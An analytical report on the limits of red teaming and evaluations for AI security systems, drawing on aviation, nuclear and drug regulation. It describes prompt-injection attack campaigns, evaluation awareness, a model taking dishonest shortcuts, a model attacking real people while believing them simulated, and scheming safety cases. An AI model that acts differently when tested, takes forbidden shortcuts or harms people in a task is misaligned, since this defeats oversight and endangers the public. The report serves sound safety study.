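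Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outside attacker would usually have to find this out first. Attackers may also be able to practise on one model before trying another. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, but those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus.

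By autumn 2026, attacks recorded in that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. They had 16 AI agents work together, sharing notes and comparing their best attempts. The swarm had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

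When older and weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When Argon itself ran the swarm, it withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in only 66. A developer could have accurately reported either 100% or 66% for the same defending model and scenarios, depending on which models attacked and how many attempts were counted.

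Two features of the experiment made the attackers' work easier. The actions they had to trigger were mostly harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading, so knowing what is dangerous did little to help a model resist. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google normally puts around its models. In a separate test, they left those protections on for an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and used a different attacker with a limit of 25 attempts. That attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios.

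### Attacking a model and attacking an organisation

These experiments are all red teaming in the sense AI developers usually mean, a search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The term used to mean something broader. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, American analysts used a red team to represent the Soviet Union. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on a whole organisation. It may probe the network, deceive employees or try to get into the building, and it also tests whether anyone notices and how they respond.

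Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers still use the term "red teaming" but have lost most of the practice. They want red teams to examine a system at every stage from proposal to retirement, and to include lawyers, managers and people who know the setting as well as engineers. Before anyone builds the system, the team should ask whether AI is needed and how an opponent might use it for their own purposes. Later it should ask how users will behave, whether monitoring produces so many false alarms that staff ignore them, and what happens when an update fails.

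If the account in the Maryland teenagers' lawsuit over the bag of Doritos is right, the police arrived after the alert had been cancelled. In that case, either a more accurate detector or a better procedure for passing on cancellations would have prevented the mistake. Testing the image-recognition model alone could not have exposed the fault in the procedure.

Even within the software, a component can pass its own test while the system fails. Chen and colleagues asked models to classify web pages as hostile or harmless, and separately gave them tasks to do on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hostile instruction during a task, it flagged the same page as hostile when asked only to classify it.

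An attacker's chance of succeeding through repeated attempts also depends on how people respond. Against the filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, an attacker has only a 2% chance of success if defenders lock them out after 20 tries. Whether defenders would do so depends on alarms, staffing and authority. The Army wants administrators to be able to halt its AI agents within seconds. The way to test this is to stage an attack while the administrators are on duty, much as some banks must do by law.

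Majumdar and colleagues make a sensible case, but they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of red teaming. They also acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over fully to AI systems, whose behaviour is probabilistic. An organisation can stage only a few full-scale attacks a year, far too few to measure a failure rate, so it would need the narrower tests as well.

### What a failed attack proves

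Adversarial testing can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, because a team that finds nothing might have succeeded with more time, access or skill. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*RAISED* (2026) describes testing a defence of the same name with PISmith, an automated attack tool that learns from its successes. In most configurations PISmith never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not adapt. The paper therefore leaves the runs out of its results and claims resistance only to fixed attacks. This caution was justified, because PISmith works well in other settings. In an experiment described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), it succeeded in 69% of practice tasks against a small model without special defences.

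That experiment also shows why a large number of discovered attacks is weak evidence of a thorough search. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden compared PISmith with a second tool, RL-Hammer, and then retrained the model separately on each tool's attacks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, yet the model retrained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack. Against the most effective of three new attacks, it failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the model retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks failed on 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so retraining on thousands of examples fixed only a few weaknesses. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons.

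Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that no number of rounds of finding and repairing weaknesses can guarantee safety. They compare a language model to conventional software, in which even simple logic creates more possible paths than anyone can test. Testers have to generalise from a sample, which requires an assumption about how errors are distributed among the paths they did not try.

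This argument rules out a guarantee, but a sample can still support some useful conclusions, such as the modest claim made for Sizewell B's software. But that claim relied on estimates of how often each kind of accident occurs, and nobody has such estimates for a deliberate attacker.

### Claims that attack tests can support

Defenders of adversarial testing can accept all this and still argue that the tests are worth doing, because when a friendly team finds a weakness, the developer can repair it before an enemy uses it. Gray Swan's organisers shared the attacks from the later competition with the companies whose models those attacks had beaten, and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes.

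Tests can also rank systems, as long as the attackers adapt. In the second competition, the models' ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it. Against Kurakin and colleagues' strongest swarm, Gemini 3.6 Flash held out in 1 of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10 and Gemini 4 Argon in 66. Differences this large would matter to a buyer.

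Better defences make attacks harder even when they don't prevent them. Improving a filter's block rate from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the number of independent attempts needed for a 50% chance of success from 693 to about 6,900, and each extra attempt is another chance for someone to notice. Some defences hold up fairly well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent, which limits an agent's actions from outside the model, let through only about 0.5–4.2% of adaptive attacks in its developers' own tests. Developers may not attack their own defence as hard as others would, so an outside team would have to confirm such figures.

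A well-founded claim from an attack test includes who the attacker was and how much effort they made. For Gemini 4 Argon, the claim might be that 16 cooperating agents running on the same model, with 320 attempts per scenario and no view of the defender's reasoning, failed in 66 of 100 scenarios. This is much more informative than "the system is secure" or "the system passed red teaming". It is useful to buyers who can judge whether the opponents they expect are weaker than those agents. A school may be able to judge this about its pupils, but the Army faces foreign intelligence services, which can make far more than 320 attempts and will not report how many they have made.

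Such a claim can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Google published its model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 and its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October. One attacker never got past Argon in 150 attempts, but another that came about a month later got past it in 13 of 100 scenarios.

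## Do test results carry over to real use?

Gemini 4 Argon's test result went out of date because the attackers improved. A result can also mislead a buyer if the benchmark measures something other than what the job requires, real conditions differ from test conditions, somebody changes the system after testing, or the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Measuring something other than the job

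A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality its users want to know about. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence directly and an intelligence test may partly measure schooling. Skill at defending a network is also hard to observe, so a tester might count how many recorded attacks an agent labels correctly. An agent could score well by memorising file names the attackers happened to use.

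Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a case like this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. Given two new images from these hospitals, one with pneumonia and one without, the network rated the one with pneumonia as more likely to show it 93% of the time. For images from a third hospital system, the figure was 82%. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored 86%. Part of the 93% score therefore reflected the network's ability to recognise the hospital. The researchers discovered this only because they had images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data.

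A benchmark can also test the right skill but score it in a way that doesn't suit the job. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

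A model can have a high single-try score and still be inconsistent over repeated tries. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. The single-try score is a reasonable measure for a program that suggests leads to an analyst who checks each one, but the 54% matters more for an agent that must take 20 correct steps to shut out an intruder.

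*Humanity's First Exam* does not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built its families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also left out tasks in which a model uses tools. Their results are good evidence that single-try scores can hide inconsistency, but a buyer would have to measure consistency on the tasks the model would do on the job.

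### Different data and different people

Testers of a face matcher can reproduce the rain and poor light of a London street by collecting pictures from the cameras the police will use. It is harder to reproduce how the operators will behave after months of using the software.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and saw a suggested grade for each one. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

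| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Based on the table, inexperienced radiologists who saw the suggestions were right about 62% of the time, and very experienced ones about 71%. Adding a person to check the machine made the results worse in the inexperienced group and barely better in the very experienced group. Five experienced readers is a small sample, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not sell. But a product that is wrong less often may give its users less practice in catching mistakes.

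*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested a task closer to security work than radiology is. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with the help of suggestions. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for military operators, a short introductory course could do more harm than good.

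Testers can narrow this gap by testing the software and its operators together, at the pace of an ordinary shift, and including some suggestions they know are wrong. In an exercise with Maven, for example, they could put yellow boxes around some harmless vehicles and count how many the operators reject.

### When the system changes

A developer can change a tested system by retraining its model, connecting a new tool or rewriting its instructions. The customer can change it too, sometimes without touching the software, as when police add faces to a watchlist. Suppose a face matcher has a one-in-ten-million chance of wrongly matching a passer-by to any one face on the list. With 1,000 faces, it would give a false alert for about one passer-by in 10,000, or about 47 of the 470,000 people who passed the cameras in Croydon. With 10,000 faces, it would give about 470 false alerts.

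An update can be unsafe even if it improves the average score. Suppose the old version of a scanner misses 50 of 1,000 test knives and the new version misses 40. The new version may find 40 of the 50 that the old one missed, but miss 30 that the old one found. Staff who had learned which knives to look out for would now be watching mostly for the wrong ones. Testers can see this only by comparing the two versions' results on each knife.

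A test result is no longer reliable once the system changes in a way that could alter the outcome in the cases tested. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes trace which parts a change affects and retest only those. Retraining a neural network can adjust millions of internal values at once, so nobody can trace the effects that way, and the safe course is to repeat the whole test. The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, so it will have to repeat its tests quickly and often.

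Even a test done shortly before release may cover an earlier version of the model. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. Its observations dated from 23 September and covered a snapshot called "Model 3 Early" in another METR report. The differences between the snapshot and the released model may have been small, but a buyer would need Anthropic to say what they were.

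Medical regulators have found a way to avoid starting again with every update. In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A law that Congress passed in 2022 lets the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

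- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it each year on images from newer scanners. The protocol would specify where the new images come from, how the maker keeps test images separate from training images, and how many bleeds the new version must find before hospitals can have it. If the new version meets the targets, the maker can release it without another application; otherwise, the maker has to keep the old version in use. The plan does not cover a new purpose, such as detecting tumours, and a maker that departs from the plan generally needs new approval.

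The old test result still lapses under this system, but the regulator has already agreed what must replace it. British and Canadian regulators joined the FDA in publishing principles for such plans in 2023. The approach suits changes that the maker can foresee and control. It would be harder to apply to an Army network agent built on another company's general-purpose model, because the contractor may not know how the next version of that model will differ. The contractor could still agree on the tests in advance and keep using the old version until the new one passes.

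### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests showed a decline in several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, so the 96% does not show how often the model behaved differently.

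*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), describes how Anthropic examined transcripts of its safety audits with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema complains that the company gives little idea of whether the awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Before that model came out, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

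Other developers have the same problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated.

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, is consistent with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden or dishonest shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice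 calls the work very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

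The two findings may be compatible. The line added to Fable 5.2's prompt revealed that there was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. If a model's guess about a test's purpose matters most, testers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount. They have to measure the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use for each model and each kind of task, which requires data from real use.

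A model can also mistake real life for a test. During a security evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Confusion between tests and real life matters for armed forces because they regularly hold exercises on the networks they defend.

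### Volkswagen's test detector

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently in tests than in real use. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

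The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned the West Virginia University study that found the discrepancy. Researchers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

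The researchers could only publish their measurements, but California's air regulator and the EPA could make Volkswagen explain them, because a carmaker needs their certificates to sell a new model. Volkswagen recalled cars in late 2014 and said it had fixed the problem. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found emissions still too high. The two agencies then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. A settlement the following year required it to offer to buy back or modify nearly half a million cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

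Volkswagen's engineers programmed the detector on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people who had ordered it. But evaluation awareness in AI can arise without anyone intending it, and cheema attributes its growth to general improvements in AI capabilities. A law against deliberate cheating would therefore not cover most of the problem. The effect on test results is also less predictable, since Volkswagen's software always made them look better, while OpenAI's models did worse in tests.

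AI used in security roles is also harder for outsiders to test than a car. The West Virginia team could drive a Passat without Volkswagen's help and measure its exhaust emissions. Outsiders cannot get hold of Maven in the same way, and no instrument measures whether an agent made a sound decision.

### Realistic tests, staged release and monitoring

Developers and buyers can make tests more like real use by replaying recorded tasks, using the customer's own tools and removing clues that the task is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes simulated deployment as one method alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits. A developer with enough recorded data can do much of this without outside authority. But a test becomes less realistic as the job changes, and an independent tester would need new records from the customer to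 keep it up to date.

Staged release avoids some of the difficulty of imitating real use by starting with real use on a small scale. A school district could put scanners in one school before buying them for twenty. If a fault causes a false alarm once in 10,000 passages, a school of 1,500 pupils who each pass once a day has a 95% chance of at least one such alarm within 20 school days. The pilot protects the other schools only if someone examines the results and can cancel the rest of the order. Staged release is also less effective against a patient attacker, because someone who discovers a flaw in the Army's network agents during a trial has good reason to conceal it until the agents defend something more valuable.

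Monitoring a system in use can catch problems that appear later, including those caused by updates or by operators' growing trust in the system. Monitoring a weapons scanner reveals false alarms but few missed knives. To count misses, someone has to keep sending testers through with knives without warning the staff. Monitoring an AI agent means checking its actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. AISI reports that this is becoming harder.

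Staged release and monitoring both depend on someone who can see the results for as long as the system is in use and can halt or withdraw it. The buyer can do this if it reserves the right in its contract and has the staff. An outside researcher usually has neither the access nor the power, and a developer that monitors its own product has to decide whether to interrupt its own sales.

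## What do aviation, nuclear power and medicine require besides tests?

Airline passengers rely on software that nobody has tested for a billion failure-free hours. Regulators accept it because they also look at how engineers decided what the software should do, how they wrote it and who checked their work. This is *process evidence*, which shows how people designed, built and checked a system, as distinct from its test results.

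### Eight steps to an autopilot

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. For an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude, they look roughly like this:

1. Engineers describe the environment, which includes the aircraft, the weather, the pilots and the sensors, along with how often each sensor fails.
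2. They write system requirements, which state the effect the autopilot should have, such as keeping the altitude within a certain range.
3. They carry out a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways in which the autopilot in its surroundings could cause harm. For example, it might push the nose down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, which limit how often each hazard may occur and call for layers of protection. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
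5. They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Remedies can create new hazards, so they repeat the analysis until nothing new turns up. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they have to consider how that system might fail.
6. They specify how the autopilot will work, and go back to the earlier steps if this reveals another hazard.
7. They build the autopilot and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements, mainly by reviewing code, analysing it with software tools and testing it.
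8. They assemble a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for one use in one environment. It supports the decision on whether the aircraft may enter service.

Testing belongs mostly to step 7. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at that step. They trace the accidents to step 5, where engineers missed a hazard or misjudged it, as with the sensor fault behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Tests seldom catch such mistakes because testers check the product against the requirements, which are themselves wrong. Step 7 may have a clean record because manufacturers put so much work into it, so the record doesn't show that verification is unimportant.

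A company that makes gun detectors for schools could follow the same steps. Its description of the environment would include crisp packets and armed police. Its hazard analysis would cover what happens between a false alarm and the arrival of officers, and might lead to a requirement that a cancelled alert reach them within 30 seconds.

Bloomfield and Rushby looked for these ideas in the safety frameworks that AI companies and governments had published by 2024. The frameworks they examined relied on weaker methods, such as red teaming followed by adjustments to the model. The main exception, a research proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, covered only three of the eight steps and left out hazard analysis.

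### Why regulators don't certify software by itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the hazards lie in the environment, so nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing where it will run. An autopilot that works well in one aircraft could be dangerous in another that responds more sharply to its controls.

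Software still has to meet general quality standards, as the metal in a wing does. Bloomfield and Rushby think most discussion of AI assurance is about this kind of quality. A good benchmark score for a language model is a little like a certificate for a batch of aluminium. The certificate is useful to an aircraft designer, but no regulator would accept it as evidence that the aircraft can fly.

### More rigour where failure is worse

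DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that American and European regulators both accept, has five levels. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. Levy and Perl note that the software's level follows from those system-level requirements. Higher levels have more objectives, and someone other than the developer has to check more of them.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
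|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition must affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
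| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The differences in the last column can determine whether testers find a mistake. Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is low *and* its landing gear is up, but the programmer has written "or" instead of "and". At level C, one test with the aircraft low and the gear up is enough to run the warning statement. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent, such as flying high with the gear down. The faulty program passes both tests. At level A, testers have to vary one condition at a time, so they also try flying low with the gear down. The warning sounds when it should not, and they find the mistake.

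This check is no use for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that every input exercises all the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test achieves 100% coverage. The paper is by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. DO-178C also expects engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the internal values of a neural network.

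### Nuclear licences and drug approvals

A company that wants to run a reactor in Britain needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR publishes its targets in advance. For someone living near a plant, the yearly risk of death from an accident there should be below one in 10,000, and the aim is one in a million. The company must submit a safety case for ONR's specialists to assess, and it may not start the reactor without permission. Once the reactor is running, the company must report incidents and review the plant's safety periodically.

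ONR asks for two kinds of evidence for computer-based safety systems. The maker has to show that it followed good practice throughout production, and independent assessors then have to build confidence in the finished system. Statistical tests like those planned for Hinkley Point C are part of the independent assessment, so the maker still has to show how it wrote the software.

Drug approval relies more heavily on testing. Doctors have prescribed many drugs before anyone understood how they worked, and regulators accept this if controlled trials show that the benefits outweigh the risks. That makes medicine a better model for neural networks than aviation, at least in this respect. But in the United States, a company normally states beforehand what the trial is meant to show, the FDA analyses the data itself, and the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

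Thalidomide shows why a regulator's power to refuse approval matters. The American company that applied to sell it in 1960 had test results, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. By the time the company gave up, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but never went on general sale in the United States.

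Regulation of a drug continues after approval because trials are too small to find rare side effects. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 patients will have it. American law requires companies to report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning about them, and the FDA can change the drug's warnings or withdraw its approval.

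### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

ONR's limit of one death in 10,000 is a choice, not a scientific finding. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought such choices should be made. In his view, technical experts should only estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be, while society decides through its democratic institutions how much of that harm to accept. He regarded giving experts that decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

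This division exists partly because experts can agree on the total harm while people disagree about how bad it is. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. The number of lost days is the same, but many people would consider the first worse. A school faces a similar choice between a scanner that causes 75 needless one-minute searches and one that causes a single false alarm, after which police hold a pupil for 75 minutes.

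In practice the division is less clear. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the same as ONR's one in 10,000, because people normally accept risks of that size in daily life. Choosing this comparison is partly a value judgement, because people may accept a risk from driving that they would not accept from a power station. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles about 100 times less readily than those caused by human drivers. Still, when an expert publishes a proposed limit, a parliament can reject it.

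Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI developers have taken over the decision about how much risk from AI is acceptable. In their account, no legislature has settled the question, so companies have substituted tests of a model's capabilities for limits on harm. A capability test might show that a model can help a beginner break into a simple network, but it does not establish how many break-ins a society will tolerate or how often the model will cause one.

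Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers use the term "safety case". In engineering, someone sets the safety target first, and the safety case is an argument that the system meets it. They say that Google DeepMind's framework lets the developer set the target as part of the safety case. A developer that chooses the target while arguing that its product meets it is unlikely to fail. They see the same trend in the Pentagon, where a task force on evaluating general-purpose models also adopted capability tests.

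The argument is strongest for finished security systems, where people can define what counts as harm. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because a developer that doesn't know how customers will use a model may have little to measure except its capabilities. The public would not be better off if companies stopped testing until legislators acted. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that capability tests can be useful when people apply systematic safety thinking to them.

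Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold for AI in defence. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a lower average error rate can conceal new dangers. A police chief might object to rejecting that threshold for face matching, because replacing officers who compare photographs by eye with a face matcher that makes fewer mistakes looks like an improvement. The argument about unpredictable failures is a good reason to look at more than the average, but not to ignore the comparison with officers.

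### Machine learning in aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators have begun to allow machine learning, starting where failure matters least. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not at first accept machine learning in level A or B components, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It also expects developers to train a model on labelled examples before installation and then leave it unchanged. Rules that EASA proposed in November 2025 would similarly limit how critical an AI system may initially be and forbid safety-related systems from learning in operation, the agency says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

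The FAA works case by case. Collins Aerospace, where one of the three engineers works, asked it to approve a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. It submitted the network's design, the conditions it was meant for, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA made no concessions for the network being a small part of a larger system.

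An international committee is writing a joint standard, ED-324, that covers only levels C and D because its members have not agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target of December. Research has reached a similar limit. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that some machine learning applications, such as reading runway signs, can fit existing processes up to level C, but they say the standard methods are not enough above that level.

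The two regulators disagree about process evidence. The FAA, one of the world's most experienced safety regulators, is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. It wants measurements of the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the situations the model will encounter. But the FAA also has the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground, in addition to asking for this evidence.

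EASA also wants evidence about the product. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), it demands proof that no safety gaps exist within the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions a system is built for. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each one. Ten conditions, each split into ten ranges, would produce ten billion boxes.

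In September 2026 EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Its latest draft guidance, released for comment in June (EASA, 2026), extends to advanced automation that may operate with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure would be catastrophic. If this provision survives consultation, EASA will be giving some weight to the harm that strict standards can do by keeping a useful system out of service.

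Nuclear regulators have moved more slowly. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), found the regulator's safety principles sound but said that the guidance would need interpretation and new reasoning before anyone could apply it to machine learning. It also warned that even robust testing can miss defects that lie between test cases.

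A regulator can also deploy AI itself, as the FAA is doing with an air traffic tool called SMART. The FAA can act as an independent judge of Collins's software, but not of its own. Democrats in Congress want an outside review of how the agency assessed SMART's risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). In November, House Democrats also asked about safety testing, training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

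### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case in which it argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests.

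In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument as they would one for a safety-critical system. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately, then worked out how the model could cause harm, looked for counter-examples, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases" against the conclusion. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield had developed with Rushby, so the team was not neutral about how a safety case should look.

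The case lacked some basic information. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The case applied to "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it purely as research.

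The reviewers challenged the first premise by citing disasters that needed no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents. But the CrowdStrike crash shows that a single harmful change can get past ordinary checks without anyone hiding it.

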